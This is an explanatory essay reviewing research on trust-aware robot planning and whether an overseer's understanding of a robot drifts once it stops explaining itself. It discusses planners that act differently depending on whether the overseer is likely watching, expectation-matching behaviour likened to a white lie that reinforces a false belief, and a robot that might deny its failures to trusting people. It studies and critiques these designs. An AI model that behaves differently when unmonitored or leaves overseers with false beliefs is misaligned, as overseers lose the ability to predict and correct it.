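# Does a Person's Understanding of a Trusted Robot Decay When the Robot Stops Explaining Itself?

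## What a person believes about a robot, and what drift means

Many robots work under an overseer, the person responsible for the robot's work, who can watch it and stop it. The overseer needs some idea of what the robot can do, what resources its actions use and what it is trying to achieve. Researchers in human-aware planning, a branch of artificial intelligence concerned with machines that choose their actions around people, treat this idea as a model and compare it with the model the robot uses to plan. The two rarely match exactly. The robot can correct mismatches by explaining its choices, but it may explain less once it has earned the overseer's trust. The overseer's model may then become less accurate over time, or it may stay as wrong as it was before.

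In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023) recruited 79 people, nearly all of them students, to supervise a simulated robot that ran errands on a grid map. One errand was to bring coffee to a room. On the map that the participants saw, the best route cost 12 (most steps cost 1), and the researchers told them to expect the robot to take the shortest path. The robot planned on a different map, where the same route also cost 12 but a shortcut that was impossible on the participants' map cost only 6.

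So an overseer who watches the robot set off along the shortcut thinks it is going the wrong way, while one who only receives the coffee doesn't see the route.

### Three models of one errand

The robot's model is everything it uses to plan: the actions it can take, the requirements, effects and cost of each action, the starting situation, and the goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, and the optimal plan is the one with the lowest total cost in the robot's own model. The overseer's model of the robot has the same parts, but they reflect what the overseer believes. For the coffee errand, suppose the two models differ only in one passage, which is open in the robot's model and closed in the overseer's.

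A person's map can also make a route look easier than it is. In another of the errands that Zahedi and Sreedharan set, the expected route came to 13 on the participants' map and the robot's preferred route came to 19. On the robot's map, the preferred route also came to 19, but the expected one came to 500. A robot that ignores expectations there is avoiding a route that its overseer wrongly thinks is easy, rather than just saving a few steps.

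The overseer also has an idea of how the task ought to be done. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from beliefs about the robot, and notes that it may come from the person's own way of doing the job, from watching experienced users or from an institution's habits. Someone who knows all about the shortcut may still think hot coffee should travel by the main corridor. That person will dislike the robot's choice but will expect it. The disagreement may be worth resolving, but it does not mean the person has a false belief about the robot.

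The robot's model can also differ from the truth. Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that the robot has the task right, and they flag this as a central assumption. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) instead assumes that neither the human nor the robot is likely to begin with a complete model. For example, the robot's map might be out of date because someone locked the passage last night. An overseer who knows about the lock and assumes the robot does too has an accurate model of the building but a mistaken model of the robot. With a better model of the robot, the overseer could have predicted that it would end up in front of a locked door.

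### Scoring a surprise, and the two remedies

Planning researchers put a number on how far a plan departs from what the person expects. They call it the explicability score:

EX(π) = −δ(π_E, π)

Here π is the robot's plan, π_E is the plan the person expects, and δ is a measure of the distance between them. The highest possible score is 0, which means the robot does exactly what the person expects. A plan is explicable in the strict sense if it scores 0, possibly after an explanation.

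The score depends heavily on the choice of distance. A common choice is the difference in cost, calculated in the person's model. The long coffee route then scores 0 and the shortcut scores minus infinity, because a plan that cannot work in that model has infinite cost. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes less extreme measures, including the share of actions that the two plans do not have in common. If every step costs 1 and the routes share only picking up and setting down the cup, then 2 of the 16 distinct actions overlap and the shortcut scores about −0.88. The score of minus infinity results from the choice of measure and is a poor guide to how surprised a real overseer would be.

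A robot facing such a mismatch has two remedies. It can do what the overseer expects and take the long route, which adds 6 units to every trip, or it can take the shortcut and explain by telling the overseer that the passage is open. This kind of explanation is called model reconciliation, in which the robot supplies facts about its own model until its plan makes sense to the person. A message also takes time and attention, but if this one uses less than 6 units, explaining is the better choice from the first delivery. Over ten deliveries, a single message replaces 60 units of detours, provided the overseer remembers it.

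Only the explanation improves the overseer's understanding, by correcting the map. The detour leaves the map as it was and, worse, gives the overseer no reason to doubt it, since everything the robot does fits. A robot can therefore get a perfect explicability score while the overseer still has a substantial misunderstanding. Both remedies also depend on the robot having a reasonably accurate estimate of what the overseer believes, and that estimate can go out of date too.

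A robot can also apply neither remedy and silently take the shortcut, which is what a trusted robot does when it stops explaining itself.

### Gap and drift

The gap is the difference between the robot's model and the person's model of it at a given time. Drift is the growth of this gap over time.

One way to measure a gap between the models is to count the facts on which they differ. A proposal in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) takes roughly this approach, tracking over time the number of edits needed to turn one set of facts into the other. By that count, the coffee gap is 1. But the count treats all facts alike, even though this one changes the whole route.

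A simpler measure is the share of the robot's next actions that the person predicts correctly. Robotics researchers have used such predictions for some time. For example, *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) reports how accurately people predicted a robot's coming actions. If the person predicts nine actions in ten correctly in both January and June, there is a gap but no drift. If the June figure is six in ten, the gap has grown, and that growth is drift.

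The robot's behavior can change while both models stay the same, so the comparison needs some care. For example, the robot might take the long route for a month to match the overseer's expectations, then switch to the shortcut. The overseer's predictions would go from nearly perfect to nearly useless overnight, even though neither model had changed. The models differed all along, but the detours hid it. A fair test gives the overseer the same situations each time, includes some where the two models predict different behavior, and asks what the robot would do if it were free to follow its optimal plan.

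Asking people to predict what a robot will do is also an imperfect way to measure what they believe about it. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people social media feeds sorted by one of 25 hidden rules, then asked them which of two new posts the rule would rank higher. People who had worked out the rule completely were right 97.5 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing, and accuracy fell steadily as their idea of the rule got further from the real one. But 8 percent of participants scored 80 percent or better with an idea that matched the rule weakly or not at all. Often they had noticed something correlated with what the rule used, such as reposts when the rule counted likes. The study tested software feeds in a single short session, so its percentages can't be applied to robots, but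 the weakness in the measure probably can. An overseer who wrongly thinks the coffee robot follows the blue line on the floor could predict every turn correctly until someone repaints the floor.

The two kinds of measure can disagree. In work on game-playing AI agents, *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) reports that one group of participants understood more of the concepts behind an agent's behavior than a comparison group did, but was no better at predicting its next move. The share of correct predictions is best read as a rough gauge of the gap, which can make the gap look smaller than it is.

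Suppose the overseer believes that the passage is closed, and the robot takes the shortcut through it without saying so. The coffee arrives, but the overseer, busy elsewhere, still believes that the passage is closed. The robot has missed a chance to close the gap, but it has not widened it. A hundred such trips would not widen it either, because the overseer's map would still be missing the same passage.

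For the gap to widen, something else has to happen.

- The overseer draws a wrong inference. Someone who does watch the robot enter the "closed" passage may decide that it ignores closures in general, and will now mispredict it in places where the two models used to agree. (Watching can help just as easily. Sreedharan and colleagues give the case of a robot that opens a door, from which an observer can infer that the door was unlocked.)
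- The overseer forgets. The robot explained the passage in March, and by September the explanation has gone.
- The robot or its tasks change. It learns of a second shortcut, or starts delivering to another floor, and nobody updates the overseer. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a search-and-rescue robot that starts with the same building map as its human commander. The maps then diverge as the robot sees the damage from inside.

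Silence removes the explanations that would have corrected the effects of these causes, though it does not cause drift itself. An explanation in September would have reminded the person of what they had forgotten, and a message about the second shortcut would have kept the two models in agreement. Whether a long run without explanation produces drift is an empirical question that depends on how often people misread robots, how fast they forget and how much robots change.

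The coffee experiment cannot show whether a person's understanding decays when the robot stops explaining itself. In Zahedi and Sreedharan's framework, the overseer's trust rises and falls from one task to the next, but the overseer's model of each task is a fixed input, and for simplicity no information carries over between tasks. The framework therefore cannot represent drift or learning. Participants rated their trust after each of ten rounds, but the researchers did not separately measure how well anyone understood the robot by the end.

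### Trust without understanding

Trust here means expecting the robot to succeed, and understanding means being able to predict how it will do the task. The two are easy to confuse because both tend to grow with experience.

Zahedi and colleagues give a formula for trust that shows how much trust and understanding can differ. The person overseeing the robot holds several candidate models of it, each weighted by how likely it seems. Trust depends on the overall chance of success, which is calculated by multiplying the chance that each kind of robot would do the job by its weight and adding the results.

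Suppose our overseer considers four possibilities. In three of them the robot is sound and always delivers the coffee, either by the long route, by the shortcut or by way of another floor. Each of these gets a weight of 20 percent. In the fourth, which gets 40 percent, the robot is faulty and gets lost half the time. The chance of success is then 0.8. Now five cups arrive in a row, but the overseer sees none of the trips. The weight on the faulty robot falls to about 2 percent, and the chance of success rises to 0.99. The three routes remain equally likely, because a delivered cup is equally good evidence for each, so the overseer can confidently expect coffee but still can't tell which route the robot takes.

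This overseer would not be trusting too much, either. Zahedi and colleagues call trust appropriate when the believed chance of success equals the real one, and the overseer's trust in a robot that always delivers would meet that test almost perfectly. Well-calibrated trust is worth having, but it isn't evidence that the gap is small.

Their experiment contains a case of roughly this kind. They showed 123 people an image of a robot and then a video of it at work, with a trust questionnaire before and after. In one version, the robot had to put a purple block in a bowl, and participants knew that it should always do its task in the easiest way. One purple block was within easy reach, but the robot cleared two red blocks off another purple block and used that one. Overall trust still rose, and ratings of the robot's performance rose sharply. Ratings of process, which cover things such as whether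 people can predict how the robot will behave and understand why it did the task that way, barely changed.

This is a small result. Only 21 people saw that video, they saw it once, and they rated their own understanding of the robot without being tested on whether they could predict its behavior. The robot was also doing something needlessly laborious, whereas the coffee robot does something clever. Still, the result is direct evidence from people watching a physical robot that success can raise trust without much changing how well people feel they understand the robot.

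The distinction also affects how to read other studies. The questionnaire in the coffee experiment combined answers about predictability, dependability, faith and trust into a single score. A high score could come from an overseer who had learned how the robot behaves or from one who had only seen the coffee arrive.

Getting used to a robot can also look like understanding it. Sreedharan and colleagues expect people to be less surprised by an odd action each time they see it. In their example of a robot waiter, ten repetitions of the same puzzling detour count as only about six and a half surprises. That figure is a modeling assumption, not a measurement, but the idea behind it is plausible. A diner who has stopped noticing the detour may still have no idea that the robot cannot fit between the tables.

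## Why a trusted robot stops explaining itself

To keep an overseer comfortable, a robot has to take detours or explain itself. This extra effort is worthwhile while the overseer is watching and might stop the robot, but it brings much less benefit once the overseer trusts the robot enough to look away. Zahedi and Sreedharan, with two colleagues at Arizona State University, built a planner that works out when a robot should stop making this effort, and tested it in the coffee experiment.

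### A choice of plan for each level of trust

For every task, the robot first prepares three plans. One is the most efficient plan that is perfectly explicable, with an explanation if it needs one. Another is the optimal plan, which never comes with an explanation. The third is a balanced plan between these two, which may include a partial explanation that still leaves the overseer somewhat surprised.

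A second calculation assigns one of the three kinds of plan to each level of the overseer's trust, with four levels in the experiments. It finds the assignment, called a policy, that has the lowest total cost over an endless series of tasks, with later costs weighted somewhat less. This problem is a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice in which each action has a cost and leads to new states with known probabilities. Here the only states are the trust levels. Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that the robot knows the current level, for instance by asking the overseer.

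After a perfectly explicable plan, trust always rises by one level unless it is already at the top. After any other plan π, the outcome depends on ω(i), the probability that an overseer at trust level i monitors the task:

P(trust rises) = 1 − ω(i)

P(trust stays the same) = ω(i) × p(π)

P(trust falls) = ω(i) × (1 − p(π))

The number p(π) comes from the explicability score. It is 1 for a plan the overseer fully expects and 0 for one the overseer finds completely unexpected. Trust can't rise above the top level, so the first two probabilities both count toward the probability of staying there.

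Under the first of these rules, if an overseer doesn't watch the robot but later finds the coffee on the table, their trust in it rises one level, as much as it would after a full explanation.

Zahedi and Sreedharan estimated the monitoring rates from their participants' choices, leaving out the group that saw the planner's policy. The rates were 0.721 at level one, the lowest level of trust, 0.638 at level two, 0.523 at level three and 0.233 at level four. If the robot follows an optimal plan without explaining it, and the overseer would find that plan wholly unexpected, trust at level three rises with probability 0.477, because the overseer isn't watching, and falls with probability 0.523. At level four, the same plan does not lower trust with probability 0.767.

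The cost of a silent plan also depends on whether the overseer is watching. If not, the cost is that of the plan alone. If so, the planner assumes that the overseer stops the robot partway, so the cost is that of the wasted steps plus a penalty for not finishing. In the coffee errand, the expected route has a cost of 12 and the shortcut 6. Suppose a stopped trip has a total cost of 20. At the lowest level of trust, the overseer watches with probability 0.721, so the silent shortcut has an average cost of 0.279 × 6 + 0.721 × 20, or about 16, which is worse than the expected route. At the highest level, that probability is 0.233 and the average cost is 0.767 × 6 + 0.233 × 20, or about 9, which is better. The shortcut becomes the better choice because the overseer is less likely to be watching, even though their map is just as wrong.

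It is less certain how much people's monitoring depends on trust. In the doctoral thesis *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction*, Zahedi (2023) fitted the rates again with 62 participants in the same game, some of whom had probably been in the first group too, and got similar results (0.673, 0.628, 0.565 and 0.282). But a person's trust correlated only weakly with their decision to monitor (−0.21), while the planner is built on the assumption that trust completely determines monitoring.

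A study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, offers a partial check on the planner's assumptions outside the laboratory. New users let the agent run without approving individual steps in about 20 percent of sessions, and they do so more often with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. That fits the planner's assumption that monitoring becomes rarer. However, the planner also assumes that interventions become rarer, while Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt more often when something seems unusual. This is only a hint that people can stop checking every step and still intervene, because supervising code is not much like supervising a delivery robot, and experience is not the same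 as trust.

### The case for going quiet

The researchers' simulated Mars mission shows why the policy makes sense. An astronaut supervises a rover that collects samples. The rover can carry several at once, but the astronaut doesn't know this and expects it to empty its store before picking up the next one, which takes unnecessary steps. The planner has the rover behave as expected at the three lower levels of trust and follow the optimal plan at the highest, where the astronaut watches 24 percent of the time. Starting from the lowest level of trust, this policy has an expected cost of 179.34, compared with 415.89 for a rover that always behaves as expected and so keeps emptying its store even when the astronaut is rarely watching.

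For the office errands, the researchers varied the monitoring rates, the weight of future costs, the values attached to each trust level and the order of the tasks. Under most settings, the robot's policy was still to behave as expected at trust levels one and two and follow the optimal plan at levels three and four.

They then recruited 79 people to test that policy. Of these, 24 supervised the trust-aware robot, 18 a robot that always behaved as expected, 17 one that always followed its optimal plan, and 20 one that chose between the two at random. Each participant played ten rounds. In each round, they could either watch the robot step by step, with the option to stop it, or label images for an extra 100 points. They earned 100 points if the robot reached its goal, lost 200 if it failed, and earned 50 if they stopped it when it was going wrong.

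Those payoffs reward people for looking away quite early. If a participant who watches the robot would catch every failure, labeling images pays better than watching once the robot seems more than 60 percent likely to succeed. Real workplaces may well be similar, since people who supervise robots usually have other work to do.

The trust-aware robot's total cost, which counted both its plans and the minutes people spent watching, averaged 155.97, compared with 3,170.20 for the robot that always behaved as expected. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust in the last round averaged 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.546 for the random one and 0.385 for the one that always followed its optimal plan. Over the ten rounds, trust grew faster in the robot that always behaved as expected than in the trust-aware robot, but the difference was not significant. That comparison included fewer than thirty people,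 so it could easily have missed a real difference.

Other work on robots supports the general strategy of earning trust first and relying on it later. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a predecessor of *Trust-Aware Planning*, a robot clearing a table moves the plastic bottles first and touches the wine glass only when its estimate of the person's trust is high enough. A robot that ignores trust starts with the glass, and the person steps in. High trust also seems to last while things go well. In the model that *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fitted to people's responses, a person with high trust always keeps it after a successful delivery.

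### Silence beat a detour, not an explanation

The large difference in cost comes almost entirely from one errand. Each level of trust had its own errand, and the routes had these costs on the robot's map:

| Trust level | Chance that the overseer watches | Expected route | Optimal route | Trust-aware robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 8 | 6 | Expected route |
| 2 | 64% | 12 | 6 | Expected route |
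| 3 | 52% | 17 | 8 | Optimal route |
| 4 | 23% | 500 | 19 | Optimal route |

Ten rounds of the third errand by the expected route would cost 170, plus at most about 30 minutes of watching. An average above 3,000 was possible only because people who came to trust the always-expected robot then gave it the fourth errand, where it spent 500 each time to do what they expected. (The published standard deviation for that group, 4,044.63, is too large to fit the reported test result, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint. The average itself is plausible given the costs of the routes.)

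The planner allows explanations in principle, but the robots in the experiment chose only between the expected route and the silent optimal one. None could tell its overseer what was wrong with the expected route and then take the optimal one, which would have cost 19 plus the cost of the message. The experiment is therefore good evidence that silence can have a lower cost than a high-cost detour, but it didn't test whether silence has a lower cost than explaining. In the coffee example above, the silent shortcut costs about 9.3 on average even at the highest level of trust. An explained shortcut costs 6 plus the message, so explaining is better unless the message costs more than about 3.3.

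An explanation that the overseer remembers also helps on later trips, which spreads the effort of giving it over more trips. The planner can't account for this benefit because it treats the tasks as independent and gives the overseer the same starting map each time. An explanation's only lasting effect is therefore trust, which an unwatched success also produces without any explanation. This is a large part of why the planner's robot stops explaining itself.

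A robot could also say less because its overseer knows more. The kitchen assistant in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) shortens an explanation according to what the user has already learned about the robot, and mentions when it gave the earlier explanation if several weeks have passed. The researchers have tested this only on synthetic data. The kitchen robot might look much like one that goes quiet because people trust it, since both say less over time. But the kitchen robot has a reason to start explaining again when it does something the user doesn't know about, even if the user trusts it completely.

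Relying on trust can also make a robot more communicative. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) found that robots designed to assume people will read their actions as rational can exploit this to pursue their own objectives more efficiently. But in the paper's game, the robots' behavior became more communicative and users became more involved.

### The planner tracks trust and nothing else

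Suppose two overseers are both at level three. One reached it after the robot twice explained that the passage was open and took the shortcut. The other reached it after two deliveries that nobody watched, and still thinks the passage is closed. The planner represents both overseers with the same state, so it chooses the shortcut without an explanation for both, although only the first would understand it.

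The policy the researchers tested on people makes this worse at the next step. At level three, the robot follows its optimal plan. Under the planner's rules, such a plan can raise trust only if the overseer doesn't watch, so everyone who moves from level three to level four does so without watching.

Under the fitted monitoring rates, if every silent plan completely surprises any overseer who sees it, the robot eventually follows its optimal plan in about 85 percent of tasks, and nobody watches roughly two thirds of those tasks. It goes back to behaving as expected only after someone sees a surprising plan and loses trust. An overseer who never looks can stay at the top trust level, and get no explanation, for as long as the robot keeps completing its tasks.

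This calculation can't represent the gap or any drift, because the planner's state doesn't include the overseer's model. Later planners show that this simplification was unnecessary. Zahedi and Sreedharan proposed treating trust as a hidden quantity that the robot must estimate, and *When To Seek Help* (2024) does so for a supervised robot that can ask for assistance, but estimating trust better doesn't tell the robot how well the person understands it. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, by Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), comes closer, with a self-driving car that keeps a running estimate of how assertive another driver believes it to be.

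The experiment could not have revealed a loss of understanding either, because participants rated how predictable the robot was but never had to predict where it would go next.

The researchers also excluded from their comparisons anyone who had monitored three rounds or fewer, reasoning that these people had not seen enough of the robot to notice how it behaved. This is reasonable in a study of how behavior affects trust, but it removes the people whose understanding is most likely to have suffered, who are also the people the policy is designed for. The reported statistics imply that about 52 of the 79 participants remained, so the analysis left out about a third of the sample.

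There is reason to doubt the rules for trust as well. In the planner, watching an unexpected plan can never increase trust. Yet overall trust rose when people watched the needlessly laborious robot in the block experiment by Zahedi and colleagues. If overseers often forgive a strange method when the result is good, silence costs the robot even less than the planner assumes, and it could start earlier. (What those overseers conclude about the robot's method is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

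The tested policy may also time its explanations badly. Zahedi points out that people with little trust in a system may hear its explanations as excuses, or as more evidence that it is confused, and suggests that a robot may have to earn some trust before explaining anything. Any explanations the policy included would come only at the two lowest levels of trust. If Zahedi is right, people at those levels are the least inclined to believe explanations, and the policy would stop explaining at the levels where people would accept them.

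*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* found a similar pattern after deliveries went wrong. A long explanation was the best way to repair lost trust. But when a person's trust was already high, it stayed high with probability 0.74 after a long explanation, 0.83 after a short one and 0.88 after the robot denied the mistake. A robot that planned only for trust might therefore explain its failures to skeptical people and deny them to trusting ones.

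### If the robot's model is wrong

The robot may aim for complete trust only because the planner assumes that it has the task right, so that an overseer who stops monitoring risks no catastrophe. Zahedi and Sreedharan acknowledge that this need not always hold. A robot that learned its model from data, for example, may have good reason to be unsure of it. (The experiment's instructions warned participants that the robot might believe things about the map that were not necessarily true, though its map was in fact the correct one.)

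They suggest including the possibility of failure in the planner. The planner would assign a small probability to the robot failing when nobody is watching, and such a failure would bring a heavy penalty and a rapid loss of trust. With the right numbers, the robot would no longer try to earn complete trust where it isn't warranted.

Suppose that one unwatched trip in a hundred fails and that each failure carries a penalty of 1,000 units. The expected penalty is then 10 units per unwatched trip. This adds an average of 7.7 units per task at level four, where the overseer skips 77 percent of trips, and 4.8 units at level three. If the penalty is large enough, the extra watching at level three becomes worth more to the robot than the freedom of level four.

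This limits trust, but the robot still has no reason to correct the overseer's map, because the penalty depends on whether somebody is watching, not on what that person believes. The robot would still treat an overseer who knows about the open passage the same as one who doesn't.

The remedy could even discourage explanation. If the other rules stay the same, a perfectly explicable plan always raises trust, including an optimal plan that the robot has fully explained. To stay at level three, the robot therefore can't explain itself fully, because that would move its overseer up to level four. An optimal plan without any explanation moves the overseer up less than half the time. The rapid loss of trust would push the robot back toward expected behavior only after a failure, and the robot might then take more detours instead of explaining itself.

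An overseer could instead decide how much to watch without relying on trust. Zahedi's thesis includes a game in which a robot chooses between a safe plan of 29 steps and a plan of 22 steps that may fail. Watching about a third of the time is enough to make the safe plan the robot's better choice. In a test with 26 students, half were told to watch at least 10 steps, and by the last round their choices were close to that figure. The other half had to work out a good amount themselves and were still significantly off. Enough watching keeps the robot on the safe plan, but a robot that behaves as expected because someone is watching does not correct the overseer's mistakes about it.

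Watching more gives the overseer more chances to notice a failure. By the fitted rates, an overseer at level three watches about half of the robot's trips instead of a quarter. But an overseer who believes the passage is closed would mostly see the robot's puzzling shortcut more often, and would have to work out alone whether the robot or the map was wrong.

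## What a person learns from watching unexplained actions

An overseer who sees the coffee robot turn into a closed passage has to guess why. The robot's map may be out of date, it may ignore closures, or it may have broken down. Each guess leads to different predictions about what the robot will do elsewhere, so watching an unexplained action can improve or worsen the overseer's understanding of the robot, depending on which guess the overseer accepts.

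### Several possible robots and an unknown one

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, treat this kind of guessing as Bayesian reasoning. The observer has several candidate models of the robot in mind and gives each one a prior, which is how probable it seems before the robot acts. Each candidate also makes some actions more probable than others, and the probability it gives to a particular action is called the likelihood. When the robot acts, the observer multiplies each candidate's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

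P(M | action) = P(M) × P(action | M) / P(action)

Here M is one candidate, and P(action) is the sum of the products for all the candidates.

A common choice for the likelihoods is a formula that makes cheap plans more probable than expensive ones:

P(π | M) ∝ e^(−β × C(π))

C(π) is the cost of plan π in the candidate model, and β is how strictly the observer expects the robot to choose the lowest-cost plan. The observer considers every plan equally likely when β is 0 and expects only optimal plans when β is very large. When β is 0.5, a plan with a cost 6 units higher than the best plan's is about a twentieth as likely as the best plan.

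The researchers use that last case to define an extra candidate, the "unknown model", which gives every possible behavior the same small probability, as if the robot moved at random. It represents the observer's suspicion that none of the other candidates is right, perhaps because the robot has malfunctioned or is doing a job that nobody mentioned. It starts with a lower prior than the others, and ordinary actions make it even less probable because some other candidate predicts them better. When the robot does something that no other candidate predicts well, the observer's belief shifts to the unknown model. The researchers measure how surprising an action is by how much belief ends up there.

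A person's surprise at a robot's action depends on what else the robot could have done. In an online test, 22 people rated the same odd path on two nearly identical maps. They found it slightly more surprising on the map that offered more routes to the goal (8.2 against 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 10).

An observer can also be unsurprised without knowing which explanation is right, because the score only requires that at least one candidate explanation fits the action. People reported little surprise whether the path they saw fitted two possible goals or only one. The difference in surprise was not significant, but with about 30 people per group, the test could have missed a modest difference.

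The third test is the most relevant to an overseer. People saw a robot start across an office and guessed its task. They knew it might be fetching coffee, fetching mail, or doing something else, and the picture also showed a plant and a trash bin. One group saw the robot set off on the path they would expect for coffee, and 28 of 31 guessed coffee. The other group saw it start on a roundabout path. Since the robot could not turn back, this path ruled out the mail, and anyone who considered only the two named tasks should have concluded that it was fetching coffee. But 27 of 30 said it was fetching neither.

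So people who saw an inefficient path did not infer the robot's real goal from it, and many decided that it was doing something else. The study used a drawing of a robot on a grid, and the plant and the bin gave people other goals to guess, but offices are full of such objects too.

### The shortcut, seen twice

The coffee errand shows how this reasoning can go wrong before it goes right. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a sign closes the passage on the overseer's map, and the overseer considers four possibilities:

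| What the overseer thinks may be true | Prior | Likelihood of the shortcut | After one sighting | After two sightings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The passage is closed and the robot respects closures (expected) | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| The passage is open and the robot knows it (true) | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| The robot ignores closures (wrong) | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Something else (unknown model) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

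The shortcut is twice as likely under the true explanation as under the wrong one, because a robot that ignores closures could also cut through other closed passages, so the overseer would expect it to use this one less often. But the wrong explanation has more than twice the prior probability. After one sighting, multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.07 × 0.3 = 0.021 for the wrong explanation and 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.018 for the true one. The products for all four explanations add up to 0.05, so the wrong explanation has a probability of 0.42 and the true one 0.36. A second sighting again doubles the true explanation's weight relative to the wrong one, making the true explanation more probable.

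An overseer who watches once and then stops therefore still thinks the wrong explanation is the most likely. At the highest level of trust, people in the coffee game watched about a quarter of the time (23 percent in the first group and 28 percent in Zahedi's later one). An overseer watching at that rate would wait about four trips, on average, for a second look.

The first sighting improves the overseer's estimate of the chance that the robot will take the shortcut next time, raising it from 5 percent to about 35 percent. But it also raises the overseer's belief that the robot ignores closures from 7 percent to 42 percent, so if there is another closed passage nearby that the robot always goes around, the overseer's predictions about that passage get worse.

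This shortcut isn't surprising by the account's measure. Belief in the unknown model is 5 percent both before and after the first sighting, even though the overseer has abandoned the expected model. The measure reflects how much of the robot's behavior remains unexplained, not whether the explanation is correct, so an overseer who quickly adopts a false explanation gets the same low surprise score as one who works out the truth.

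The second sighting helps so much because the calculation counts every trip as new evidence. Real robots are more repetitive. If a robot that ignores closures uses the same closed passage every day, seeing it there on Tuesday adds almost nothing to seeing it there on Monday, and the wrong explanation remains more probable than the right one.

The robot's own behavior may also be partly responsible for the high prior on the expected model. Under the policy that Zahedi and Sreedharan tested, the robot takes the routes people expect until they trust it. Suppose an overseer starts out undecided about whether the passage is open, and expects the long route nine times in ten if it is closed but only one time in five if it is open. After seeing the robot take the long route twice, the overseer thinks the odds are about 20 to 1 that the passage is closed. If the passage is actually open, watching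 the robot has made the overseer's understanding less accurate. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) compares such behavior to a white lie, since it makes the interaction easier by reinforcing a false belief.

### When more watching doesn't help

Now suppose this is the only closed passage on the robot's usual rounds. A robot that ignores closures has nothing else to cut through, so both explanations predict the shortcut equally well, and each sighting leaves their ratio at 7 to 3 in favor of the wrong one. As the overseer watches more trips, they become nearly certain that one of the two is right, but the probability they give the wrong one levels off at about 70 percent. They could tell the two apart only in a different situation, such as a new delivery route where the robot goes around a closed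 passage.

The problem is worse if the true explanation never occurs to the person watching. In her thesis's framework for repeated interaction, Zahedi assumes that the person is unaware of the robot's real model and gives it a prior of zero. Zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero, so by this reasoning no amount of watching can teach the person the truth. An explanation could, because it adds the real model to the possibilities the person considers.

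The overseer's belief then depends on the other explanations on the list. If the 0.03 in the table goes to the expected model instead, the overseer is about 97 percent sure after two sightings that the robot ignores closures. If the overseer doesn't think of that explanation either, only the expected and unknown models remain. Belief in the unknown model then rises from 5 percent to 21 percent after one sighting, 57 percent after two and 87 percent after three. This overseer doesn't know why the robot uses the passage, but does know that the list is missing an explanation.

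The second overseer may be better off, because a puzzled person has a reason to ask. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a survey that tests whether people who are more surprised by a robot are more likely to want an explanation. It presents six household tasks in which the robot does something unexpected. If more surprised people are more likely to want an explanation, an overseer who has settled on a wrong one is among the least likely to ask for the right one.

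A prior of exactly zero is probably too strict for real people, who can think of new explanations after the fact, as Sreedharan and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper. They suggest that this is partly why people find an odd action less surprising when they see it again. A false explanation would also reduce the surprise, and they leave open how a robot could tell which new explanation a person has formed. Their framework also covers only single interactions.

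There is some evidence that people often fail to think of the rule behind what they observe. In the social media experiment by Popowski and colleagues, people saw the results of a hidden rule without any explanation. For rules the researchers expected people to grasp, 61 percent of participants thought of an idea that matched the rule closely or completely. For the other rules, fewer than 1 percent did. People who had the right idea rarely had trouble applying it, so finding it was the harder part. A delivery route gives an observer more information than a list of posts, but an overseer watching a robot must also work out a rule from examples.

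### What exposure can teach

People can learn to predict a robot's movements by watching it without explanation. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) tested this in *Familiarization to Robot Motion* with HERB, a two-armed robot that reached for a bottle on a table. The 25 online participants saw a picture of the robot and the bottle, imagined how the arm would move, and then chose which of three videos of possible movements matched what they expected. They did this for six situations. They then watched 13 videos of the robot's real movements, with the bottle in a different place each time, and took the same test again, without ever being told the right answers.

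Before watching the 13 videos, people picked the real movement from three options 62 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from guessing. Afterward, they picked it 77 percent of the time. This is direct evidence that people can learn to predict how a physical robot will move from examples alone, at least when it moves fairly naturally.

Accuracy reached 84 percent for bottle positions that had appeared in the videos, but it did not improve for two positions that the researchers had left out of the videos. Participants didn't seem to notice this lack of improvement. They agreed that they had become better at predicting how the robot would move in a new situation (5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7), and they were confident that they could predict it (5.76).

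The conditions also favored learning. The robot did one simple task, the examples ran from easy to hard, and the researchers told people to try to learn from them. Taking the test beforehand may also have shown people what to look for. Dragan and Srinivasa expect familiarization to have similar limits in everyday use. An overseer there would have none of this help, and one who watched only occasionally while doing other work would probably learn less.

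Learning to predict the robot also made people willing to stand closer to it. In a separate laboratory experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa asked 16 people to stand beside the robot, as close as they could without the arm hitting them. After watching the example movements, people stood about 7 inches closer than before. On average they chose nearly the right spot, but 8 of the 16 stood too close. The researchers suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it discourages people from trusting the robot too much. This is unconfirmed, since the increase in people standing too close was only marginally significant.

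### Examples that fail to teach

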